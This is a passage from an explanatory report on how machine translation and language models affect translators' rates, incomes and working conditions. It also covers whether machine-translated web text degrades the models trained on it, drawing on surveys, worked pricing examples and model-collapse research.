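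Marketplace clients can also replace a translator more easily than most clients can. Someone who needs a two-page letter translated can paste it into ChatGPT and accept the result. A manufacturer that orders manuals in twelve languages needs consistent terms and someone to take responsibility for mistakes, so it may keep its agency. But the agency can use machine translation and send the drafts to its freelancers for post-editing. These freelancers may get as many jobs as before but earn less from each.

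Employees are better protected than freelancers, at least for a while. At Canada's Translation Bureau, for example, staff numbers have fallen much more slowly than the amount of work. Teutloff and colleagues expect ordinary labour markets to follow the online marketplaces, but more slowly. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's study of American local labour markets supports this for Google Translate, which slowed the growth of translator employment well beyond freelance websites. There is not yet a comparable study of ChatGPT's effect on agency or staff translators.

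## What has happened to translators' rates, incomes and working conditions?

*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) found that the median agency rate in Belgium in 2024 was €0.09 a word for translation and €0.05 for post-editing. At those rates, a post-editor has to edit 1.8 times as many words an hour as a translator translates to earn the same. Most of the recent surveys of translators report lower rates or less work, but they rarely measure whether post-editing saves enough time to make up for the lower rate.

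### How agencies set the price

Agencies usually apply the word rate to the source text so that they can calculate the fee before work starts. Swiss translators more often charge by the line. Some count the lines of the translation, so they earn more when it is longer than the original. With either unit, translators earn the same for a difficult paragraph as for an easy one of the same length.

Translation memory discounts then reduce the fee. The agency typically pays the full rate for new words, part of it for fuzzy matches, and little or nothing for exact matches. Belgian freelancers reported such discounts from 72% of the agencies that gave them translation work and 81% of those that gave them post-editing. The discounts are much less common among direct clients, who hire the translator without an agency, at 23% for translation according to Girletti and Lefer's Belgian report, *Survey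 on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025).

In Girletti and Lefer's study, 59 of 81 Belgian translators and 76 of 94 Swiss translators chose hourly rates as the best way to charge for post-editing. But Belgian agencies paid by the source word in 63 of 79 cases. A translator paid by the word works longer for the same fee when the machine draft is poor. If the rate is hourly, the agency pays for the extra time and cannot tell its client in advance exactly what the job will cost.

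An agency can also set the fee afterwards, by measuring how much of the draft the translator changed. The translator then earns nothing for checking sentences that turn out to be correct, and has a reason to make unnecessary changes. In a focus group that Girletti and Lefer describe, representatives of British agencies said the least useful payment methods were this one and hourly pay.

### What a 2,000-word job pays

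Suppose the printer maker's agency sends out a 2,000-word scanner manual at the Belgian median rates. The translation memory has exact matches for 300 of the words and fuzzy matches for another 500. The agency pays 20% of the rate for the exact matches and 60% for the fuzzy ones. Each agency sets its own discounts, so these are only an example. The fee then covers the equivalent of 1,560 words:

1,200 + (0.6 × 500) + (0.2 × 300) = 1,560

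The table shows the fee under each pricing method, and what the translator earns per hour at four speeds.

| Pricing method | Fee | 250 words an hour | 400 words an hour | 720 words an hour | 1,000 words an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation rate | €180.00 | €22.50 | €36.00 | €64.80 | €90.00 |
| Translation with memory discounts | €140.40 | €17.55 | €28.08 | €50.54 | €70.20 |
| Post-editing | €100.00 | €12.50 | €20.00 | €36.00 | €50.00 |
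| Post-editing with the same discounts | €78.00 | €9.75 | €15.60 | €28.08 | €39.00 |

Someone who translates 400 words an hour from scratch finishes the manual in five hours and earns €36 an hour. To earn the same hourly rate from post-editing, they have to work at 720 words an hour and finish in about two hours and 47 minutes. If the agency also applies the memory discounts, they have to finish in two hours and ten minutes.

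Translators can more easily make up for the discounts on ordinary translation, because a good match saves time. At 400 words an hour, the 1,200 new words take three hours. The translator still earns €36 an hour if the other 800 words take no more than 54 minutes. That may be realistic for a manual in which only the product name has changed, but not if the old translations contain mistakes or use terms the client no longer uses.

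These are gross earnings. A freelancer also has to cover tax, software, holidays and the unpaid hours spent finding clients.

### How far have rates fallen?

The largest reported rate cuts come from interviews with translators. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that a big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same from that agency. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field cut per-word rates by about 50% when they introduced post-editing.

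The reporter met these translators while researching a book about technological change, so they may have had unusually bad experiences. But the 50% cut is close to the gap in the Belgian figures, where the median post-editing rate is 44% below the translation rate. The subtitling cut is much steeper, and no comparable survey shows how common it is. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* by Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas (2026) is the largest study of European subtitlers and other audiovisual translators. It surveyed 1,966 people in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and found persistent insecurity and little connection between experience and income, so AI cannot have caused all of the trade's problems.

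Rates for translation from scratch have fallen less. Girletti and Lefer compared their results with a 2018 survey by the Belgian translators' association. Agencies still paid an average of around €0.10 a word, while the average rate from direct clients had fallen from €0.13 to €0.12. Belgian consumer prices rose by a little over a fifth in those years, so the agency rate had lost almost a fifth of its real value and the direct-client rate about a quarter. The one-cent fall is approximate because different people answered the two surveys and the averages are rounded to the nearest cent.

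Average pay per word can also fall while translation rates stay the same, if work moves to lower-paid post-editing. Belgian freelancers who offered post-editing said that it made up 27% of their workload on average. If that means 27% of their words, and they translate the rest at the median agency rate of €0.09, they earn an average of €0.079 a word, 12% less than if they only translated.

*Freelance Translator Rates*, which uses a survey from early 2023, found that median hourly rates hardly increased after a translator's tenth year in the profession. Many respondents did not raise their rates regularly because they feared losing clients. Inflation like Europe's in 2022 is especially costly for translators who rarely raise their rates.

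### What the surveys show

The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) is the longest-running source on the European market. In its 2022 edition, before ChatGPT existed, 77% of independent professionals were concerned about price pressure, according to Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*. The 2024 edition, which 919 freelancers answered, was the first in which freelancers as a group reported falling prices and less work.

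ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) found a further decline in revenue. The survey scores respondents' reported changes in revenue from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase). Freelancers averaged −0.31 for 2024 and agencies −0.40. These scores show the direction of change but not how much money respondents lost.

Another European survey from 2024 may describe much the same market, though its results seem more positive. Girletti and Lefer report that about 70% of its 600 respondents had stable or rising rates, and 35.5% had less work. If 20% of translators raise their rates, 50% keep them and 30% lower them, then 70% have stable or rising rates, but more translators lower their rates than raise them.

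National surveys give more detail about income. In the UK, *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI). The institute's summary, *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (ITI, 2026), adds a figure on fair pay.

| Survey | Dates | Responses | Result |
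|---|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and colleagues, UK | August–September 2024 | 381 of 2,762 members invited | A quarter felt fairly paid for their experience |
| Girletti and Lefer, Belgium | June–August 2024 | 176 | 38% satisfied with their income, 49% dissatisfied |
| Girletti and Lefer, Switzerland | October 2024–January 2025 | 194 | 60% satisfied with their income, 27% dissatisfied |
| Bowker and Rodrigues, Quebec | November–December 2025 | 175 complete, of about 2,750 invited | Many believed that AI had cost them work or clients |

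Bowker and Rodrigues report that many translators in the Quebec survey believed they had lost work or clients because of AI, though some were unsure. Many also had clients who insisted on AI tools. Fewer reported that a client had come back after a bad experience with AI. Even so, 44% had mixed feelings about AI in the profession, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative.

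The Society of Authors, a British union whose members include many literary translators, asked a similar question in January 2024. Among the translators who answered, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Nearly 800 people took part, but most were writers and illustrators, so the translators' percentages come from a much smaller group.

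All of these samples could be unrepresentative. Translators who are angry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would exaggerate the losses. The surveys also miss people who have already left the profession, which would understate the losses, and this problem grows as conditions get worse. The number of freelancers who answered ELIS fell by 29% between 2024 and 2025, and 57% of those who remained said they earned enough from freelancing. If the lowest earners left first, that percentage could hold steady while the profession as a whole became poorer.

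The samples also contain few beginners. In the UK survey, the average respondent was 54 and had 20 years of experience, and almost half of the Quebec respondents had worked for at least 21 years. These translators have had time to find good clients. But older people may work less by choice, so the UK average of 27 hours a week does not necessarily mean that translators cannot find enough work. Still, ITI reports that 78 respondents mentioned insufficient work in their written comments.

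The difference between Belgium and Switzerland probably has more to do with clients than with AI. Almost all the Swiss translators worked for direct clients and 41% for agencies, while 78% of the Belgians worked for agencies. In Belgium, 67% were satisfied with their earnings from translating for direct clients and 33% with those from translating for agencies. For agency post-editing, the figure was 21%, the lowest in Girletti and Lefer's Belgian report.

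### The strain of post-editing

Checking a machine translation can take more concentration than translating from scratch. The translator has to compare the draft with the source, and mistakes in fluent sentences can be easy to miss. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that post-editing is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Another translator described the pressure to work fast enough to maintain an hourly income without missing any errors. Čermoch said that post-editing had taken away everything enjoyable about the job.

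The UK survey suggests that such complaints reflect a wider pattern. The more post-editing translators did, the lower they scored on general wellbeing, control over their work, overall satisfaction and the perceived fairness of their pay, and the less they felt the work used their skills. But those who did more post-editing tended to enjoy it more, presumably because people who dislike it avoid it if they can.

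Sakamoto and colleagues measured correlations, so they cannot say whether post-editing makes translators unhappy. Translators with few clients may have to accept post-editing, and having few clients would also reduce their sense of control. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same translators before and after their agencies switched to post-editing.

Translators are not especially unhappy at work. Sakamoto and colleagues compared them with British university staff who had answered similar questions in 2019. Translators did better on wellbeing, stress, working environment, work-life balance and relations with the people who gave them work. They did worse only on control over their work, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.45 for university staff. In Belgium, 64% of freelancers were satisfied with their job, far more than were satisfied with their income.

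Some translators refuse to post-edit. Bowker and Rodrigues report that in a 2022 French survey, 57% refused because they found it uninteresting or badly paid. The Financial Times heard from many experienced translators who refuse it, and found that people with less skill and experience are taking their place. If so, the average quality of post-editing may be falling while the machine drafts improve. The newspaper also heard that more companies are publishing machine translations without post-editing, so accepting the lower rate for post-editing may not protect a translator's work for long.

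### Who keeps the gain from faster work?

Language models make professional translators faster. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Ali Merali gave 300 translators 1,800 tasks in total, to be done either with one of thirteen language models or unaided. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% quicker, got better marks and earned 16.1% more a minute, including bonuses. The gain in speed was four times as large for less skilled translators.

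The translators in this trial earned more partly because their fee stayed the same when they used better models. If a task takes 12.3% less time and pays the same, earnings per minute rise by 14%, which is most of the 16.1% increase Merali found. An agency that knows the work is faster can reduce the fee. At the Belgian median rates, post-editing has to take 44% less time than translation before the translator earns more for the same time. Merali's 12.3% comes from comparing one model with another, so it doesn't show whether post-editors save that much time.

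Freelancers can sometimes keep the gain by using machine translation on their own initiative. If the client still pays €180 for the scanner manual and the translator finishes it in three hours instead of five, hourly pay rises from €36 to €60. Girletti and Lefer report that this independent use is increasing significantly. The translator keeps the gain only while clients neither expect a lower price nor object to how the text is produced.

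When agencies cut the fee, they do not seem to keep most of the difference. Agencies in the 2025 ELIS survey reported a stable gross margin of 38% on translation. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, mainly payments to translators. If the agency in the example earns 38% on both kinds of work and has no other direct costs, the money for the scanner manual divides as follows.

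| | Translation | Post-editing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | €290 | €161 | −€129 |
| Agency keeps | €110 | €61 | −€49 |
| Translator receives | €180 | €100 | −€80 |

In this example the client gets the whole gain, while the translator earns less and the agency makes less gross profit. The agency may still make more profit overall if post-editing lets it handle many more jobs with the same staff.

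Clients may actually be getting a smaller share of the savings. ELIS does not report separate margins for post-editing, and 88% of the agencies that answered had revenue below €5 million. Large agencies can bargain harder with freelancers, and freelancers in the same survey complained about them in particular. Some Belgian translators believe that agencies make large profits at their expense. But the stable average margin suggests that small agencies, at least, are passing most of the savings on to their clients.

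An estimate by CSA Research, a market research firm, also suggests that clients have gained. According to *L'agence de traduction en 2026* (Barbier and Munch, 2026), a presentation by the French association of translation agencies, the firm estimated the market at $49.68 billion in 2023, down 4.5% from 2022, with broadly stable volumes. If clients bought about as much translation and paid less in total, the average price must have fallen.

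### Is the industry shrinking?

Slator estimates that the language industry's revenue fell by 2.7% in 2025. Revenue at service companies, which include agencies, fell by 5.1%, while technology platforms grew by nearly 20%. If those two groups make up the whole market, platforms had about a tenth of the revenue in 2024. For every $100 that clients spent that year, service companies lost about $4.60 in 2025 and platforms gained about $1.90. As in China, part of the money is moving from agencies to technology companies.

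Nimdzi, another research firm, reports growth, but it and Slator measure different markets. Slator's total was $31.7 billion in the 2025 report that Sakamoto and colleagues cite, while Nimdzi put the industry at more than $70 billion for 2024. A broader definition includes more interpreting, dubbing and other services that can grow while written translation shrinks. ELIS Research notes that companies that focus on interpreting and audiovisual work are reportedly thriving. Large companies can also grow by buying smaller ones, which adds to their revenue without creating work for translators.

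European figures conflict on which agencies are losing most. In the ELIS survey, half of the agencies reported lower revenue in 2024, with an average fall of 19%, and 18% reported higher revenue, with an average rise of 16%. If revenue at the rest was unchanged, the average agency lost between 6% and 7%. Agencies with revenue below €10 million did badly, while other research suggested that large ones were coping better.

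HitHorizons' *Europe's Language Services in Decline* reports the opposite pattern. The company, which sells business data, calculates that the sector's revenue fell by 11% between 2022 and 2024. The thirty largest companies lost 37% of their revenue and 44% of their employees, while the others' revenue grew by 7%. Losses that large in two years may partly reflect reorganisations or missing accounts, since a multinational agency can move revenue and staff between subsidiaries. The overall decline is easier to believe because ELIS and CSA Research also found one.

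ELIS Research also calculates an index of whether agency owners plan to invest or withdraw. Its average across countries fell from 0.89 in 2020 to 0.68 in 2021, then recovered to 0.94 by 2023. It dropped again to 0.58 in 2024 and 0.53 in 2025, the lowest in the series. The pandemic can explain the first fall but hardly the second. In the 2025 edition, 77% of agencies that commented on the decline blamed structural changes in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology, and only 9% blamed external factors such as the economy.

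### Work that has held up better

Direct clients still pay considerably more than agencies. In Switzerland, the median rate per word was equivalent to €0.25 for direct clients and €0.16 for Swiss agencies. Swiss freelancers also charged direct clients about 94 francs an hour for post-editing, slightly more than for revising a human translation, so post-editing is not always badly paid, at least when the translator sets the price. But the most skilled translators may also be the best at finding direct clients, so a typical agency freelancer might not earn as much by switching.

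Translators often hope that specialising in high-risk texts will protect them, since a mistake in a contract or a drug leaflet can cost far more than the translation, but the evidence is mixed. The Chinese company recovered much of its lost income by concentrating on medical work, while the translator who told the Financial Times about the 50% cut handled legal and financial texts. Law and medicine were the most common specialisms in the Belgian survey, where almost half of the respondents were dissatisfied with their income. Girletti and Lefer did not report income by specialism, so it is unclear whether the legal and medical translators did better than the rest.

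Entertainment, arts and culture provided more business in the 2026 ELIS survey, according to Bowker and Rodrigues. Čermoch's experience with television subtitles shows that more business does not necessarily mean better pay. Literary translation is harder to replace where publishers and readers value an individual translator's style, but it was badly paid long before ChatGPT. Girletti and Lefer describe a 2018 Finnish study in which literary translators earned less than business and audiovisual translators. Many could not live on books alone if they lost their commercial work.

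## Does machine-translated text harm the models trained on it?

More companies now publish machine translations that nobody has corrected, and some of these end up in the web text that developers collect for training. Models that learn from other models' output can get worse with each generation, but how much worse depends on what else they learn from. In translation, the danger is greatest for languages with little human writing online.

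### Model collapse in the simplest case

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n people, which roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The researcher calculates the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and throws the measurements away. The researcher then draws n new values at random from a bell curve with that mean and variance, calculates both again from them, and repeats the process.

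Some of the spread disappears each time. The calculated mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the values are closer to it on average than to the true mean, and the calculated variance comes out slightly too small:

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With n = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. In a typical run only about 13% is left, but a few runs keep much more and pull up the average.

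Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance corrects this bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant only because a few increasingly rare runs have enormous variance. The mean also drifts, because each round adds a new random error that later rounds don't correct.

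Words can disappear in the same way. Suppose a program counts how often each word occurs in a text, generates a new text of the same length by drawing words at those frequencies, then repeats the process on the new text. If a word is missing from one text, it cannot return in later rounds. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original has roughly a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance.

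### From bell curves to language models

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it read each short passage and write a continuation. They used these continuations, which made up a collection as large as the original, to train the next generation of the model.

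They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose when later generations trained only on artificial text. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

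The later models mostly produced more predictable text, but they also made some errors that the original model would never have made. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model trained on artificial text mentioned "St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires".

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including a catastrophic rise in average error, the loss of rare material and the appearance of invented material. They note that perplexity in this experiment levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In their reading, the models had begun to produce invented material, but their average error was not growing without limit.

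### Replacing human text or adding to it

Older web text remains available after a model is trained, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing earlier training data with synthetic data and adding synthetic data to it. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch. The error on unseen stories rose from round to round when each new collection replaced the previous one, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier stories.

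The larger amount of text explained only part of the difference. When purely synthetic collections grew at the same rate, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues could calculate what happens for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If round i adds one new batch to i − 1 earlier ones, the new batch is only 1/i of the total, so its random error moves the model by about 1/i and adds about 1/i² to the squared error. In the table, the first model's squared error is set to 1.

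| Use of synthetic data | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces all earlier data | 1 | 100 | No limit |
| Replaces it, in ever larger amounts | 1/i | 5.2 | No limit, but very slow growth |
| Joins all earlier data | At most 1/i² | At most 1.63 | Never above 1.65 |

In the experiment with stories, even the "real" data was synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset. The experiment is still good evidence that keeping the original data protects a model, but it is weaker evidence about the variety of human writing. In a related test with pictures of faces, adding synthetic images to the real ones greatly slowed the damage, but the generated faces still lost minor features such as glasses.

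### What has later research settled?

Later theory has confirmed that keeping the old data usually prevents runaway collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves this for a broad class of statistical models, even when real data becomes a vanishing share of the total. It also constructs artificial cases where the usual assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. A developer with only synthetic data could also prevent collapse by generating more of it each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that if the sample doubles every round, the squared error in an estimated mean never exceeds twice that of the original sample. However, doubling the sample every round would soon require an impractical amount of computing.

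The web also keeps gaining new human text, which developers often cannot tell apart from machine output. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied this situation using bell curves in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. They found that the estimates eventually become correct if each new batch contains any fixed share of real data, even if nobody labels which data is real, but this can take a long time. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves about as fast as with real data alone, so halving its squared error takes twice as many rounds. If 90% is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many.

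*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It cites evidence that adding small, fixed proportions of real data does not stop collapse, and calculates that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a related result, "strong model collapse", in which even a small proportion of synthetic data stops a model from improving as the dataset grows.

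Experiments with larger language models suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters at least as much as the proportion. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, some on web pages that another model had rephrased and others on textbooks that it had written from scratch around a few keywords. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. When the synthetic textbooks made up two-thirds of the training data, models did worse than those trained on web text alone.

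Machine translation is more like rephrasing, since its content comes from an existing text, usually one that a person wrote. That is a reason for optimism, although Kang and colleagues tested only English and one round of training.

Catastrophic collapse therefore looks unlikely for large models. Schaeffer and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but expect models to lose some rare material and say nobody knows how much. For a translator, rare material includes regional words, unusual names and whole languages.

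### How much of the web is machine translated?

The best-known measurement comes from Amazon researchers Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They started from CCMatrix, a huge collection of web sentences paired by meaning, and joined the pairs into groups, so that an English sentence with a Spanish and a Portuguese version became one group of three. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

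| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Estimated translation quality | Average length in English | Conversation and opinion, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 characters | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 characters | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 characters | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 characters | 40.1% |

Sentences that exist in many languages are shorter and more poorly translated than those that exist in only a few. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the short opinion sentences and found that most came from low-quality articles, such as one offering six tips for new boat owners. They concluded that someone had probably produced these articles in English for advertising revenue and then machine-translated them into as many languages as possible.

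The last three rows add up to 57.1%, which is the share of *translated* sentences that exist in three or more languages. People sometimes misquote it as the machine-translated share of the web. Most web sentences have no known translation. Only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had a counterpart in another language, and those figures include originals and human translations.

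The proportions are much higher in smaller languages. A sentence in one of the ten languages with the least text in the collection appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages, but did not give an exact figure.

This evidence is indirect, because human translators also put some texts into many languages, as they do with EU law in 24 languages. The software that built CCMatrix also tends to score machine translations as closer matches than human ones, which may have inflated the machine-translated share. But the pages date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT, so the share today could be considerably higher.

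A newer study, *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), checked the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used training collection, both by hand and with software. At least 29.8% of the pages were machine translated, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. Without the Hebrew pages, the machine-translated share was about four in ten. Only 42.2% of all the pages came from known Yiddish sources.

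### The loss of variety

Machine translation tends to use a less rich and varied vocabulary than human translation, as Moorkens and colleagues report from earlier research. One reason is that translation software usually favours the most probable words. Suppose that 60% of translators call the printer's cover *Abdeckung*, 30% *Deckel* and 10% *Klappe*. A model that has learned these proportions could reproduce them by choosing words at random in the same proportions, but this method would cause more mistakes elsewhere, so developers normally make the model favour the more probable words, such as *Abdeckung*.

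They can do this by lowering a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.3, *Abdeckung* rises from 60% to 91%, *Deckel* falls to 9% and *Klappe* to 0.2%. If a second model learns from this output and uses the same setting, *Deckel* falls below 0.1%.

Two rounds are enough here, whereas the bell curve took 100 rounds to lose most of its variance. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models trained only on synthetic stories also got worse faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, the setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

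Yiddish shows what such a loss can look like. Many everyday Yiddish words come from Hebrew or Aramaic. Katz and colleagues found that these made up 10.2% of words on the pages from known Yiddish sources, but only 3.6% on the machine-translated pages. They then had Meta's general language model Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, translate more than 5,000 sentences from English. Hebrew-origin words made up 1.6% of the content words in its translations, compared with 6.2% in the human-written Yiddish versions. For "family", Llama often used a Germanic word instead of the Hebrew-origin one. The result was understandable but sounded less like real Yiddish.

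This is consistent with Llama having learned from machine-translated pages, but Katz and colleagues did not test that directly. Llama may instead have seen too little Yiddish and filled the gaps with words close to German. Separating the two explanations would require training one model with the machine-translated pages and another without them.

More human text helped. When the researchers trained Llama further on 915 million words of Yiddish from trusted sources, the share of Hebrew-origin words rose to 4.7%. The new model's translations into Yiddish scored 75.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, compared with 59.6 for the original Llama.

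### Small-language Wikipedias

Bad translations on Wikipedia can do more damage than the same text elsewhere, because developers often repeat Wikipedia articles several times in their training data as examples of good writing. In some small languages, Wikipedia is also one of the largest collections of text online.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, found that almost none of its articles came from Greenlandic speakers, and he deleted most of the articles. Wikipedia's language committee later agreed to close the edition.

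Many of the contributors presumably meant well. Someone who does not speak Greenlandic cannot tell that a translation is nonsense, and there are few readers to correct it. A developer may then use the article to train translation software, which the next contributor uses to write another article. This is a real-life version of the replacement experiment, with hardly any original text to stabilise the system. But nobody seems to have measured how much worse these articles have made any particular model.

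Not every small edition has this problem. Katz and colleagues counted the Yiddish Wikipedia among their trusted sources, but it supplied fewer than 3 million words, while digitised books supplied 723 million. Languages with few printed books have no comparable reserve of human-written text.

### Why deliberate synthetic translation works

Developers also deliberately train models on machine translations, and the models usually improve. In back-translation, the clumsy machine-made sentences serve only as input, whereas a model trained on machine-translated web pages learns to produce such sentences.

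TranslateGemma's developers trained it on machine translations, but they used only the best-scoring of many attempts and kept human translations for many smaller languages. The owner of an advertising site has no reason to take such care, because a bad translation can also earn money.

TranslateGemma also learned from Gemini, a model that had not learned from TranslateGemma. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other and finds that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable. It collapses if errors reach it from models that keep retraining without a stable source of their own. Training once on a good model's output is therefore much safer than having models retrain on each other's output indefinitely, provided the good model already handles the language well.

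### Can developers filter out bad translations?

Filtering out machine translation would be easy if software could recognise it reliably. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 to judge single sentences without seeing the original. On English translations of EU documents, the three models recognised only 16% to 23% of the machine translations and wrongly flagged 26% to 32% of the human ones. A developer who deleted the flagged sentences would have removed a larger share of the human translations than of the machine ones. The models did better in Spanish, where they caught almost 60% of the machine translations.

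Smaller programs trained specifically to detect machine translation were very accurate on legal texts translated by systems whose output they had seen in training. They missed many more machine translations when the system or subject was new. They did better on longer passages, since a few sentences contain more clues than one.

Bad translations were easier to detect than good ones, and they presumably harm a model more, so filtering is more useful than the detection rates suggest. But such a filter would let through fluent text with a limited vocabulary.

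Automatic quality scores can miss the same problem. In the Yiddish experiment, COMET scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with how many of the expected Hebrew-origin words a translation contained. These scores can fail completely for small languages, as when scoring programs in the 2026 WMT contest rated fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.

Developers can sometimes exclude machine-translated text without having to recognise it from its wording. ParaCrawl's developers told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of the sentence pairs they had collected in some smaller languages. Thompson and colleagues also suggest filtering out sentences that appear in many languages, though developers would have to make exceptions for sources such as EU law. Developers can also start with sources that people have checked, as Katz and colleagues did,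 but this takes more work and requires someone who knows the language.

Even human-made archives need some care, because post-edited text can resemble machine translation more than unaided human translation does, according to research cited by Yemanberhan and colleagues. An agency that files post-edited manuals as human translations may therefore make its archive somewhat less varied without noticing.

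### Which languages and texts are at risk?

Models are fairly safe from serious harm in English, German, French and Spanish. Developers have enormous collections of older human text in these languages, people keep writing more, and quality scores work comparatively well. The models are more likely to gradually lose variety in style than to lose basic ability.

The languages most at risk are those that translation software supports but in which people publish little online, such as Yiddish. Machine output can make up a large part of the available text in these languages, and developers often lack both reliable scores and colleagues who speak them. Languages without machine translation have so far avoided this problem because nobody can mass-produce articles in them. They lose that protection when a translation service adds them, possibly long before its output is good enough to publish.

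The harm also depends on the type of text. Parliamentary debates and legislation have large archives that professionals have checked, so developers can keep training on those even if the rest of the web gets worse. In a printer manual, it may even help if every German translation calls the cover *Abdeckung*. The risk is greater for fiction, jokes and everyday conversation, where the less probable word is often the right one.

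## Will enough new human translation be produced?

Developers can avoid much of the machine-translated web by training on archives that people have checked. But part of every archive goes out of date each year, as manufacturers design new parts, governments rename ministries and slang changes. Translators have to replace the outdated material, at least if the software still needs human translations.

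### An illustrative model

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose human translators produce 10 million words of technical German a year, and 10% of the useful stock goes out of date each year. The stock settles at 100 million words, because at that size it loses as much as it gains.

Then translation software arrives, and each year works like this:

stock next year = 0.9 × stock + new human words

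automated share = 0.9 × stock ÷ need (but never more than 90%)

total words = 10 million × (1 + automated share)

new human words = total words × (1 − automated share)

The "need" is the stock the software requires to reach its best performance, at which it can do 90% of the translation alone. In the third line, clients order more because translation is cheaper. At 90% automation they order 19 million words instead of 10 million, and humans translate 1.9 million of them.

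The table compares software that needs 100 million words with software that needs only 10 million. Stocks and new human words are in millions.

| Year | Need of 100 million: stock | Automated share | New human words | Need of 10 million: stock | Automated share | New human words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 1.9 | 100 | 90% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 75 | 68% | 5.4 | 67 | 90% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 68 | 62% | 6.2 | 47 | 90% | 1.9 |
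| Long run | 65 | 59% | 6.5 | 19 | 90% | 1.9 |

When the software depends heavily on new human translation, the loop partly corrects itself. As the stock of translations ages, the software becomes less useful, clients go back to human translators, and their new work stops the decline. In practice, developers would also be improving their methods, so a shortage of data would probably slow progress rather than make translations worse. When the software needs little new human translation, the stock shrinks by four-fifths without affecting the software's performance, and human translators permanently lose 81% of their work.

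A translator who does 2,000 words a day for 220 days a year produces 440,000 words. The field therefore employs about 23 translators at first and only four once the software arrives. In the high-need case, it eventually needs 15. The model assumes that those 15 people are available, although most will have spent years doing other work.

### Which numbers decide the outcome?

The software can keep doing 90% of the work indefinitely if

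yearly loss rate × need ≤ new human words at 90% automation

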